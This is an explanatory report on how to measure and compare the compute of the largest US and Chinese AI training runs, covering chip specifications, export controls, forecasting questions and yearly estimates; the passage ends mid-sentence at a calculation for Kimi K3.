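# The compute ratio between the largest US and Chinese AI training runs, and whether China can narrow it by clustering domestic chips

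## Background: training compute, AI chips and export controls

The compute ratio is the number of arithmetic operations used in the largest US training run of a year, divided by the number used in the largest Chinese run. Forecasters estimate both numbers, and the ratio is a rough measure of the gap between the two countries in artificial intelligence. Using more computation has for years been one of the more reliable ways to make a model more capable, and since October 2022 the US government has tried to keep the best AI chips out of China. China makes its own AI chips, but they are weaker. One claim is that it could compensate by connecting very large numbers of them, since it has ample electricity to run them.

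### Training runs and how to measure them

A large language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text, using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets these numbers. In pre-training, the first stage, the model works through trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), and the software adjusts the parameters at each step to make the correct next token slightly more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text but follows instructions poorly. In post-training, developers make it usable by training it further on examples of good answers and then applying reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same problems many times, and the software adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Pre-training used to take nearly all of the compute, but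 reinforcement learning has grown a good deal since the first "reasoning" models of late 2024, so counting only pre-training may now leave out a large part of the run's compute.

Developers measure training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. The unit does not depend on the machine, so runs on American and Chinese chips can be compared on the same scale. Outsiders can estimate a run's FLOP either from the size of the model and its data or from the number of chips and days used. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls fairly regularly as training FLOP rises. However, FLOP does not measure the quality of the data or of the training method, so two runs of equal FLOP can produce models of quite different ability.

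In a dense model, every parameter is used to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component that sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Training compute depends on these active parameters rather than the total. All 671 billion still have to fit in the chips' memory, and tokens have to travel to whichever chips hold the chosen experts, so the design saves arithmetic but puts more load on memory and on the links between chips.

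FLOP/s measures a chip's speed in operations per second. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic for Nvidia's H100, the American chip usually used for comparison. It also cites tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which H100s reached 700 to 750 trillion on large matrix multiplications, which are among the easiest tasks for such a chip. For Huawei's Ascend 910C, it cites a DeepSeek test that found about 60% of an H100's performance, and converts this to 593 trillion FLOP/s, or about 80% of the 910C's own peak. The conversion is generous because it uses the H100's peak rather than its measured speed. If DeepSeek meant 60% of the measured speed, the 910C reached about 435 trillion, or 58% of its peak.

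A full training run gets less out of its chips than a test of this kind, because the chips also wait for data from memory and from one another. Frontier models need tens of thousands of chips, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, points out that the waiting grows at that scale. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into the model's own calculations while training proceeds. Runs also lose time when chips fail and engineers have to restart from the last saved state, and uptime is the share of time that training is actually under way. At peak speed, 10,000 H100s would perform 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. With an illustrative utilisation of 40% and uptime of 90%, they would perform 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

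### What is in an AI chip

The AI "chip" that a data centre buys is a package of several pieces of silicon, and Epoch AI describes its main parts. The processor die, or logic die, does the arithmetic. Stacks of memory dies, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), sit beside it. Both rest on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon whose dense wiring carries data between them over thousands of very short paths. Manufacturers cannot make a single die much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers now place several side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins two large dies with eight stacks of HBM.

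Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, limits how much of a chip's computing speed a developer can use. So does the bandwidth of the links between chips, because chips constantly exchange intermediate results during training. The figures below come from Blablová and Rahman, except for those in the last column, which are each chip's 16-bit speed divided by that of the H100.

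| Chip | Released | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link bandwidth (GB/s) | Speed relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 | 3.3 | 900 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 8.0 | 1,800 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 2,500 | 8.0 | 1,800 | 2.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 2022 | 376 | 1.6 | 392 | 0.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 752 | 3.2 | 540 | 0.8 |

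### Precision and the H100-equivalent

A chip's advertised speed depends on its precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. Using 8 bits instead of 16 lets the same area of silicon do roughly twice as many operations and halves the memory each number needs. It also increases rounding error, which can make training unstable, so many developers have moved only part of the work to 8 bits and keep the more sensitive steps at 16 or 32. Developers first used 4-bit arithmetic for inference (running finished models), and training with it is newer and harder.

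Manufacturers often quote a chip's speed at the lowest precision it supports, because that gives the largest number. The B300 has a peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and 13,500 trillion at 4 bits. Huawei's Ascend 950 reaches 2,000 trillion at 4 bits, about the same as an H100 at 8 bits, so the two chips look equal if the precision is omitted. Epoch AI rates the newer Huawei chip at about half the speed of an H100 when both run at 8 bits.

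The H100-equivalent (H100e) is meant to measure all chips on one scale. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. Epoch AI uses total processing performance (TPP), which is speed multiplied by the number of bits and also appears in US export rules. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000 at either 16 or 8 bits, because halving the precision doubles the speed. For newer chips, the result depends on which precision is used. A B300 is worth 2.5 H100e based on its 16-bit TPP and 3.4 based on its 4-bit TPP, so two careful counts of the same stock of chips can differ by about a third.

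Huawei's older 910C chip can do 8-bit arithmetic only on whole numbers, which developers rarely use to train large models, so training runs on it mostly use 16 bits. An H100 peaks at about 2,000 trillion FLOP/s in 8-bit floating point, against 752 trillion for the 910C at 16 bits. For a developer who would train in 8-bit floating point on H100s, a 910C is therefore equivalent to 0.38 of an H100, half of what the usual conversion gives.

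H100e also leaves out memory, links between chips and software, so it is a better guide to how much arithmetic a country could do on paper than to how much training its developers get done. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor die and therefore the same H100e. The 950PR has cheaper memory that moves 1.6 terabytes a second, while the 950DT has HBM that moves 4 terabytes a second. Huawei intends the 950PR for the stage of inference in which a model reads its input, where arithmetic speed matters more than memory speed. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the H200 (an H100 with more and faster memory). Its H100e is very low, yet ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for inference. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, which has been refined for more than fifteen years, and Huawei's through CANN, which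 dates from 2019. According to Blablová and Rahman, developers often describe CANN as unstable and badly documented. Because of this software gap, Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips fall further behind in practice than their H100e suggests.

### The companies

Nvidia, in California, designs most of the world's AI chips but doesn't manufacture them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the processor dies, and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The largest American AI developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Google trains its models largely on chips it designs itself.

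Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, designs the Ascend chips and increasingly relies on SMIC, China's leading foundry, to make their processor dies. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips, according to Epoch AI. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is trying to supply the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Some of these products have not been fully domestic. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

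ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is among China's largest buyers of AI chips. Alibaba runs a cloud business, develops the Qwen models and has a chip-design unit, T-Head. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and became known worldwide in January 2025 with its R1 reasoning model. Moonshot is a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models. Meituan, best known for food delivery, has trained a series of models called LongCat. The leading Chinese developers still relied mainly on Nvidia chips in mid-2025, according to Blablová and Rahman. US limits on Nvidia's sales therefore directly affect how large a Chinese training run can be.

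### US export controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export controls on chips. The controls cover many goods made abroad with American technology, so they apply to TSMC. On 7 October 2022, BIS restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic performance and link bandwidth, along with tools for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which roughly matched the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but had slower links. In October 2023, BIS set much stricter limits on arithmetic performance that covered the A800 and H800, and Nvidia developed the H20 to stay within them.

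US controls on chipmaking tools depend on allies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and the Dutch government has blocked their export to China since 2019. Japan began requiring export licences for more chipmaking tools in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same in September. On 2 December 2024, BIS extended its controls to HBM and more types of equipment. The following month, it tightened the rules requiring foundries to check whom they are making chips for, after TSMC dies were found in Huawei's processors. The nominal buyer of those dies was Sophgo, another Chinese firm.

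Since then, policy on finished chips has changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, which stopped sales, and three months later it told Nvidia it could resume them (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). The Chinese authorities then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the far stronger H200, and in January 2026 BIS began reviewing licence applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. The conditions include testing the chips in the United States, a 25% tariff and a cap on shipments at half of what American customers receive (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*).

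Few of the AI chips that Washington approved for Chinese companies had reached China by July 2026. Washington approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips from December 2025 to May 2026, according to a figure released by a congressional committee (Khaleej Times, *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). By then Beijing was holding up imports because it wanted its companies to buy domestic chips. In August it let in the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

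By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong, according to Reuters reporting relayed by Financial Express. The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, which would be $4,000 per chip for 600,000 chips, a small fraction of an H200's price. Either Nvidia booked much of the stock elsewhere or the reported stock is too high.

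On 17 November Nvidia said that it no longer ships licensed Hopper chips to China. The halt covers both the H20 and the H200, which are Hopper chips. Nvidia gave no reason and did not say whether the halt is permanent. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his post that month and regained it within weeks. He was still arguing for sales to China in early December, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

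Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, and BIS had long advised that its rules did not cover selling computing time, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will give companies with a Chinese parent access to more than 12 million TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 750 H100s, far too few for a frontier training run. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers, and it covers chips already installed abroad if their use changes.

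How restrictive the rule will be depends on enforcement, which has barely begun. China's Commerce Ministry called the rule a breach of the understandings between the two presidents and warned of countermeasures. A week later, it extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* interprets the extension as a decision to wait.

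## How the ratio is defined and calculated

Developers rarely publish the FLOP used in a training run, so forecasters usually have to estimate both the US and the Chinese figures. They also have to choose which two runs to compare, and that choice can change the ratio more than estimation error does.

### Estimating a run from the model

The model method needs two facts about the run:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

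The factor of 6 is the number of FLOP that training takes per active parameter for each token. The forward pass, which processes the token, takes one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass works out how to change each parameter to reduce the error. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that this takes two calculations per layer, each about as large as the forward pass: one for the layer's own parameters and one to carry the error back to the previous layer. Together they add 4 FLOP. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer trains on the same text twice, its tokens count twice.

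For mixture-of-experts models it is important to use the active parameters. Using the total for DeepSeek-V3 would overstate its compute 18 times.

The formula leaves out most of the computation in attention, the step in which the model relates each token to others in the text. This computation grows with the length of the text. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect of this omission for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. The error would be larger for a model trained mainly on passages of more than 100,000 tokens.

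Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem. The model first generates its attempts using only forward passes, which take about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. The developer may throw many attempts away and then train on the rest at the full 6 FLOP. An analyst who knows only the size of the pre-training dataset misses all of this compute. Many developers don't disclose even that size or the number of parameters.

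### Estimating a run from the hardware

The hardware method needs no knowledge of the model:

training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × uptime × seconds

Suppose a developer trains on 100,000 H100s for 90 days in 16-bit arithmetic, with 40% utilisation and no interruptions (an uptime of 1). The total is 100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 1 × 7.8 million seconds, or about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act give the same formula without a term for uptime, so anyone who uses it has to subtract lost time from the duration. This is worth doing for a cluster of 100,000 chips, where hardware fails roughly every 30 minutes, according to Erben and colleagues.

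Outsiders rarely know the utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which sets out the rules for its model database, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. Erben and colleagues give 20–60%. In the example above, the narrower range gives a total of 2.3–3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the wider one gives 1.5–4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Numerical precision is another possible source of error. An analyst who assumes 16 bits for an 8-bit run, or the reverse, can misestimate its compute by up to a factor of two. The European Commission and Epoch AI both count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, which raises the total for developers who train in 8 bits. Training in 8 bits is practical on H100s but mostly not on Huawei's 910C.

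Unlike the model method, the hardware method counts reinforcement learning and everything else the developer did on those chips. That includes failed attempts, side experiments and the training of other models, unless the analyst knows how much of the cluster was used only for the run. The method misses work done on other companies' machines, such as when a developer pays to generate training data with another firm's model.

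Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model when it has enough information, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilisation. Erben and colleagues cite earlier research in which the two methods typically agreed and differed by at most a factor of two. That suggests the formulas are sound, but an analyst may have no good inputs for either one when a developer is secretive.

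In such cases Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from benchmark scores. For each of many benchmarks, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute it knows. It then uses the curves to estimate how much compute a model with a given set of scores probably needed. Better data or training methods also raise scores, and this method counts that improvement as extra compute. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by fitting the curves to models of similar efficiency.

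### Which runs to compare

The largest run "of a year" can mean the largest that took place in that year or the largest whose model was released that year. Most forecasters use the release date because developers announce it. According to Erben and colleagues, state-of-the-art runs usually last two to four months, so a model released in spring may have done most of its training the year before. The difference matters because training compute grows quickly. In Epoch AI's data up to January 2025, the compute used to train the largest models from outside China grew 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, shifting the date of the American run by six months, but not the Chinese one, changes the ratio by a factor of about two.

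A training run can be classified by its developer's country or by the country where the chips are. Chinese companies also train abroad, and those runs count as Chinese only under the first rule. Epoch AI classifies by developer, and labels a model Chinese if at least one of the organisations behind it has its headquarters in China. That rule is better for judging what Chinese companies can build, while location is more relevant to China's electricity and data centres. Neither rule isolates domestic chips, because a Chinese company can train in China on Nvidia hardware. Testing whether Ascend clusters can close the gap therefore requires looking separately at runs on Chinese-made chips.

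Forecasters also choose whether to compare each country's largest run of the year or its largest run to date. If American developers spent a year releasing smaller models, the annual ratio would drop even though they could still repeat their earlier, larger runs. Using the largest run to date avoids this, but an old run or a wrong estimate can then stay in the comparison for years.

Epoch AI compared the ten largest models to date in China with the ten largest from all other countries, so its figures are not quite a comparison with the United States. It used ten models per group because the single largest gave too few data points for a reliable trend. From late 2021, the training compute of the top ten grew 2.9-fold a year in China and 4.8-fold elsewhere. For the single largest models, the rates were 3.1 and 4.2. Epoch AI considers the trends not very sensitive to this choice, which is fair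 for each group's growth, but the differences compound in the ratio. Over three years, the gap would widen by a factor of 4.5 at the top-ten rates and 2.5 at the single-largest rates.

There is less agreement about which computation belongs to a run. For the most powerful models, the European Commission asks developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and reinforcement learning. It also includes generating synthetic training data that is not public. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Developers may leave out failed experiments, evaluations and the training of reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues' own principle would exclude synthetic data,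 because other developers can reuse it, but they acknowledge that the EU AI Act's recitals list it as something to count.

Epoch AI records fine-tuning in a separate column, and decides what counts as fine-tuning partly by how the developer describes the work. It could therefore record two similar reinforcement-learning stages in different columns. A ratio based on pre-training alone avoids this problem, but it will be too low if American developers use a larger share of their compute for reinforcement learning than Chinese developers do, and too high if they use a smaller share.

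The Commission also lets developers leave out the compute used to train the "teacher" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI points out that a strong teacher can give the student more capability per FLOP than other training does. If a Chinese company distils an American model, it benefits from American compute that isn't counted in the Chinese total. The compute ratio can still be accurate in that case, but it is a weaker guide to the gap in capability.

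Finally, forecasters can use only the compute figures that developers disclose, or they can include inferred ones. Using only disclosed figures can leave out the most important models. Epoch AI's data initially had no compute estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Epoch inferred values for 11 such models from benchmark scores. Adding them barely changed the trends in that analysis, but an inferred figure can matter more in a ratio between two single runs, where it may be the whole numerator.

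### A worked example

The runs below are invented. Compute is in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Run | Developer | Location of chips | Trained | Released | Pre-training | Reinforcement learning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | American | United States | Year 1 | Year 1 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| B | American | United States | Year 1 | Year 2 | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| C | American | United States | Year 2 | Year 3 | 80 | 40 | 120 |
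| D | Chinese | Malaysia | Year 2 | Year 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| E | Chinese | China | Year 2 | Year 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The baseline ratio compares the largest US and Chinese runs released in year 2, classified by the developer's nationality and with reinforcement learning included. These runs are B and D, and the ratio is 5. Each of the other rows gives the year 2 ratio after a change to this definition.

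| Definition | American value | Chinese value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 (B) | 8 (D) | 5.0 |
| Pre-training only | 24 (B) | 6 (D) | 4.0 |
| Largest run released so far | 60 (A) | 8 (D) | 7.5 |
| Average of the two largest released so far | 50 (A, B) | 6.5 (D, E) | 7.7 |
| Location of the chips | 40 (B) | 5 (E) | 8.0 |
| Year of training | 120 (C) | 8 (D) | 15.0 |
| Year of training and location of the chips | 120 (C) | 5 (E) | 24.0 |

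The ratio ranges from 4 to 24 even with no uncertainty about the runs. The year of training has the largest effect here because run C is much bigger than the earlier American runs, as is often the case when compute is growing several-fold a year. If B's developer disclosed nothing and an analyst inferred 80 from B's benchmark scores instead of the true 40, the starting ratio would double to 10.

### How errors combine

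Estimates of training compute are usually uncertain by a factor rather than by a fixed amount. Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three grades, each with a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 31. Epoch AI grades its GPT-4 estimate "speculative" because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training.

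The ratio of two uncertain estimates is less certain than either estimate. The errors are expressed as factors, so the calculation uses their logarithms. If the two errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, their squares add. With an error factor of 3 for each estimate, the combined error is √((ln 3)² + (ln 3)²) = 1.55, which corresponds to a factor of e^1.55, or about 4.7. An estimated ratio of 10 then has a 90% range from about 2 to 47. If the American estimate is only "likely" and the Chinese one is "confident", the combined factor is about 13. If the American estimate is "speculative", the combined factor is about 37, and a ratio of 10 hardly establishes which country had the larger run.

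Better disclosure would make the ratio much more accurate. The European Commission expects developers to report training compute to within 30%, and two independent estimates that accurate would give a ratio correct to within a factor of about 1.45.

Errors in the two compute estimates can be correlated. If an analyst assumes 40% utilisation for both runs when the true figure is 30% for both, the error cancels out of the ratio. But if American clusters reach 40% and Chinese ones 20%, the same assumption makes the ratio half its true value. Choosing each country's largest run from uncertain estimates also introduces bias, because the run with the highest estimate is more likely than the others to be overestimated. This bias is stronger for the country with more candidate runs and poorer information.

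### What forecasters have asked

The main forecasting questions cover thresholds, differences, delays and locations, not the compute ratio itself. Each combines the definitions above in a different way.

In September 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2025), a crowd forecasting programme run by the American research institute, asked whether a US or a non-US organisation would train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before 1 June 2027. The largest known training run at the time was xAI's Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. RAND classifies a model by its developer's country and dates it by its publication. For training compute, it uses the developer's own figure if there is one and otherwise Epoch AI's estimate, even if Epoch AI considers that estimate uncertain. A model developed jointly by American and Chinese organisations would appear in neither of the two lists RAND tells forecasters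 to consult, but Epoch AI would label it Chinese.

On 27 January 2026 the RAND Forecasting Initiative's crowd forecast put the chance of a training run passing 10²⁷ at 86% for a US organisation and 56% for a non-US one, up from 81% and 55% on 17 December 2025. The non-US figure includes every other country, so the implied chance for China is at most 56%. The two probabilities don't imply a compute ratio, because both countries could pass 10²⁷ with runs of very different sizes. By August 2026 the RAND Forecasting Initiative had shut down, ten months before the question was due to close.

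The forecasting site Metaculus (2025) measures the gap as a difference by asking how many more FLOP the largest model from a non-authoritarian country will have than the largest from an authoritarian one on 1 January 2030. The question classifies models by country of origin and appears to use the largest model to date from each group. In July 2025, the median of 23 forecasters was 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 6.1 × 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁶. By 4 June 2026, the median had risen to 3.6 × 10²⁵, with 28 forecasters.

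The difference between two training runs can grow while their ratio falls. If the American run grows from 5 to 50 units and the Chinese run from 1 to 25, the difference grows from 4 to 25 but the ratio falls from 5 to 2. The Metaculus median for the difference, 3.6 × 10²⁵, is surprisingly small. With Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶, a difference that small would require an authoritarian country to have trained a model with at least 4.6 × 10²⁶, and the ratio would be at most 1.08. Some forecasters may expect China to catch up, but with so few participants, it seems as likely that many entered a number early and never revised it.

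An older question, which Metaculus (2023) closed to new forecasts in January 2025, asks how many months a Chinese actor will lag a Western one in training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. The median of 14 forecasts was 11.6 months, and the middle half ranged from 6.6 to 16.1 months. This delay can be converted into a ratio using the leader's growth rate. At 4.2-fold a year, the leader's largest run grows about fourfold in 11.6 months, so the ratio would be about 4 when the Chinese actor reached 10²⁶ FLOP.

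On 9 May 2026, the question *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^26 FLOP in China before 2027?* stood at 73% on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. The question counts runs by location, so a Chinese company's run in Malaysia would not qualify. A yes requires a credible report that the run took place in China, with a clear calculation of its FLOP, and an unreported run would resolve the question as no. The 73% therefore combines the chance of the run with the chance of good evidence about it. The market is also very small. One trader described a bet of 25 units as moving the probability from 65% to 70%.

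A second Manifold question, which stood at 75% on the same day, asks whether the largest training run to date will have taken place in the United States as of the end of 2030. The remaining 25% covers more than a Chinese lead. It also includes the possibilities that an American company carries out the largest run in another country and that nobody provides credible evidence of where the largest run happened.

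### Splitting the ratio into factors

To see what China could change, it helps to break each run into parts. A country has some total amount of AI compute, measured at peak speed. One developer uses a share of it for the country's largest run, turns a fraction of the peak speed into training, and keeps going for some length of time. Multiplying the four gives the FLOP of the run, and dividing the American product by the Chinese one gives:

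compute ratio = (total compute, US ÷ China) × (concentration share, US ÷ China) × (delivered efficiency, US ÷ China) × (duration, US ÷ China)

The total has to match the definition of the run, so if a Chinese company's training abroad counts as Chinese, the Chinese total has to include the foreign chips it rents. The concentration share is the fraction of that total used in the largest run. Delivered efficiency is utilisation multiplied by uptime, corrected if the developer trains at a different precision from the one used to count the chips, as often happens with Huawei's 910C.

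Epoch AI has used a similar breakdown to explain why training compute grew about 4.2-fold a year. In its median estimates, hardware speed grew 1.4-fold a year, the number of chips 1.7-fold and training time 1.5-fold. Utilisation is the factor most needed to compare Nvidia and Ascend clusters, but it has the least data. Epoch AI left it out because it had figures for only 22 models, whose utilisation rose by about 10% a year.

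China can partly compensate by training for longer. If a Chinese developer trained for nine months and an American one for three, the last factor would be one third. But Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months (90% range 6 to 14 months) are a poor use of resources, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. A longer run also finishes later, when the American run it has to match may be larger.

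Comparing the computing capacity of single data centres combines the first two factors, provided that each run stays on one site. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. That is a gap of about 14 to 1 before any difference in efficiency or duration.

Clustering domestic chips is meant to narrow the ratio by raising China's concentration share, the share of its compute used in its largest run. If China doubled that share and nothing else changed, the ratio would halve. But a larger cluster has more chips that can fail and more traffic between them, so lower efficiency would probably offset some of the gain.

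## The largest American and Chinese training runs since 2023

The best available estimates suggest that the largest American training run of 2025 used about 33 times as much compute as the largest Chinese one, though the estimates for both runs are weak. No ratio can be calculated for 2026 because there is no known public estimate for the largest American run.

Most of the values below come from Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP and the table behind its comparison of American and Chinese models. The value for Kimi K3 comes from the standard formula and an assumed number of tokens. Runs appear under the model's release year and the developer's country, and compute is in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

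| Year | Largest American run | Basis and certainty | Largest Chinese run | Basis and certainty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra: 5.0 | Benchmark scores and hardware; low precision | None known above 1.0 | Gap | Above 5 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B: 3.8 | Parameters and tokens; high precision | GLM-4-Plus: 3.6, or Doubao-pro: 2.5 | GLM: benchmark scores, low precision. Doubao: parameters and tokens, high precision | 1.1 or 1.5 |
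| 2025 | Grok 4: 50 | Scaled up from Grok 3; speculative | Qwen3-Max: 1.5 | Speculative | 33 |
| 2026 | No known estimate | Gap | Kimi K3: 2.2 | Parameters and assumed tokens; weak | Cannot be computed |

### 2023 and 2024

Epoch AI's list has no Chinese model from 2023, so the ratio for that year was above 5 if the list is complete. The list may be incomplete, because Epoch AI could not rule out 22 other models. The ratio also depends on how Gemini 1.0 Ultra is dated, since Google announced it in December 2023 but opened it to users in February 2024. If the later date counts, the largest American run of 2023 was GPT-4 Turbo, at 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the ratio was above 2.

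The 2024 ratio of 1.1 is probably too low, and 1.5 is a better estimate. The lower figure depends on GLM-4-Plus, a model from the Beijing start-up Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), whose compute Epoch AI inferred from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the average error was a factor of 2.2. The method overestimated the compute of all three Chinese models in the test: DeepSeek-V2 by a factor of 4.6, Qwen2.5-72B by 1.9 and Qwen2 by 1.1. If the estimate for GLM-4-Plus is too high by the geometric mean of those errors, about 2.1, the true figure is 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and ByteDance's Doubao-pro was the larger run, which gives the ratio of 1.5.

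The 2024 ratio of 1.5 depends heavily on counting runs by release year. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025 but probably did most of the training in 2024. Counting runs by training year would raise the 2024 ratio to 14, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3.

### Grok 4

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a published compute estimate. From what it knew about Grok 3's training and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled it up, Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours. That is equivalent to running 100,000 H100s for 102 days, which would cost about $490 million to rent. Epoch AI puts the total compute at 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but warns that the estimate is very uncertain because xAI's public statements are often vague.

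The true total may be lower than 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the H100's 16-bit peak, 246 million H100-hours would give 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the estimate implies 57% utilisation. Large runs usually reach 30–50%, which would give 2.6–4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 17 to 29 times Qwen3-Max's compute. However, if xAI trained in 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high, reaching 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP would require only 29% utilisation.

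Reinforcement learning makes the estimate harder still. According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI said it used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as on Grok 3. If both models had the same amount of pre-training, Epoch AI's figures would mean that reinforcement learning rose from about 5% of Grok 3's compute to a third of Grok 4's. During reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time generating text, which leaves their arithmetic units waiting for memory, so they usually perform fewer FLOP per hour than in pre-training. The Grok 3 figure is also uncertain, since Epoch AI gives 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in one table and 4.6 × 10²⁶ in the other.

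Without xAI, the 2025 ratio would be 10. Epoch AI's speculative estimates for other American models are much lower than for xAI's, at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, probably because a larger run would have delayed the release.

### The largest Chinese runs

Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, has about a trillion total parameters. Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute, 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is speculative. However, the largest Chinese run of that year used at least 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure Epoch AI calculated for Huawei's Pangu Ultra from its parameters and tokens. The 2025 ratio therefore cannot be much above 45 if the Grok 4 estimate is right. The other leading Chinese models of 2025 used less compute, mostly between 3.5 and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.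 Moonshot trained one of them, Kimi K2 Thinking, on Nvidia H800s, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's Moonshot claims to build models with fewer high-end AI chips* (2025).

Moonshot released the much larger Kimi K3 in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token. Moonshot has not disclosed the number of training tokens, so Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, assumed 35 trillion, the figure Meituan gives for LongCat-2.0, a model it says it trained on Chinese chips. The standard formula gives:

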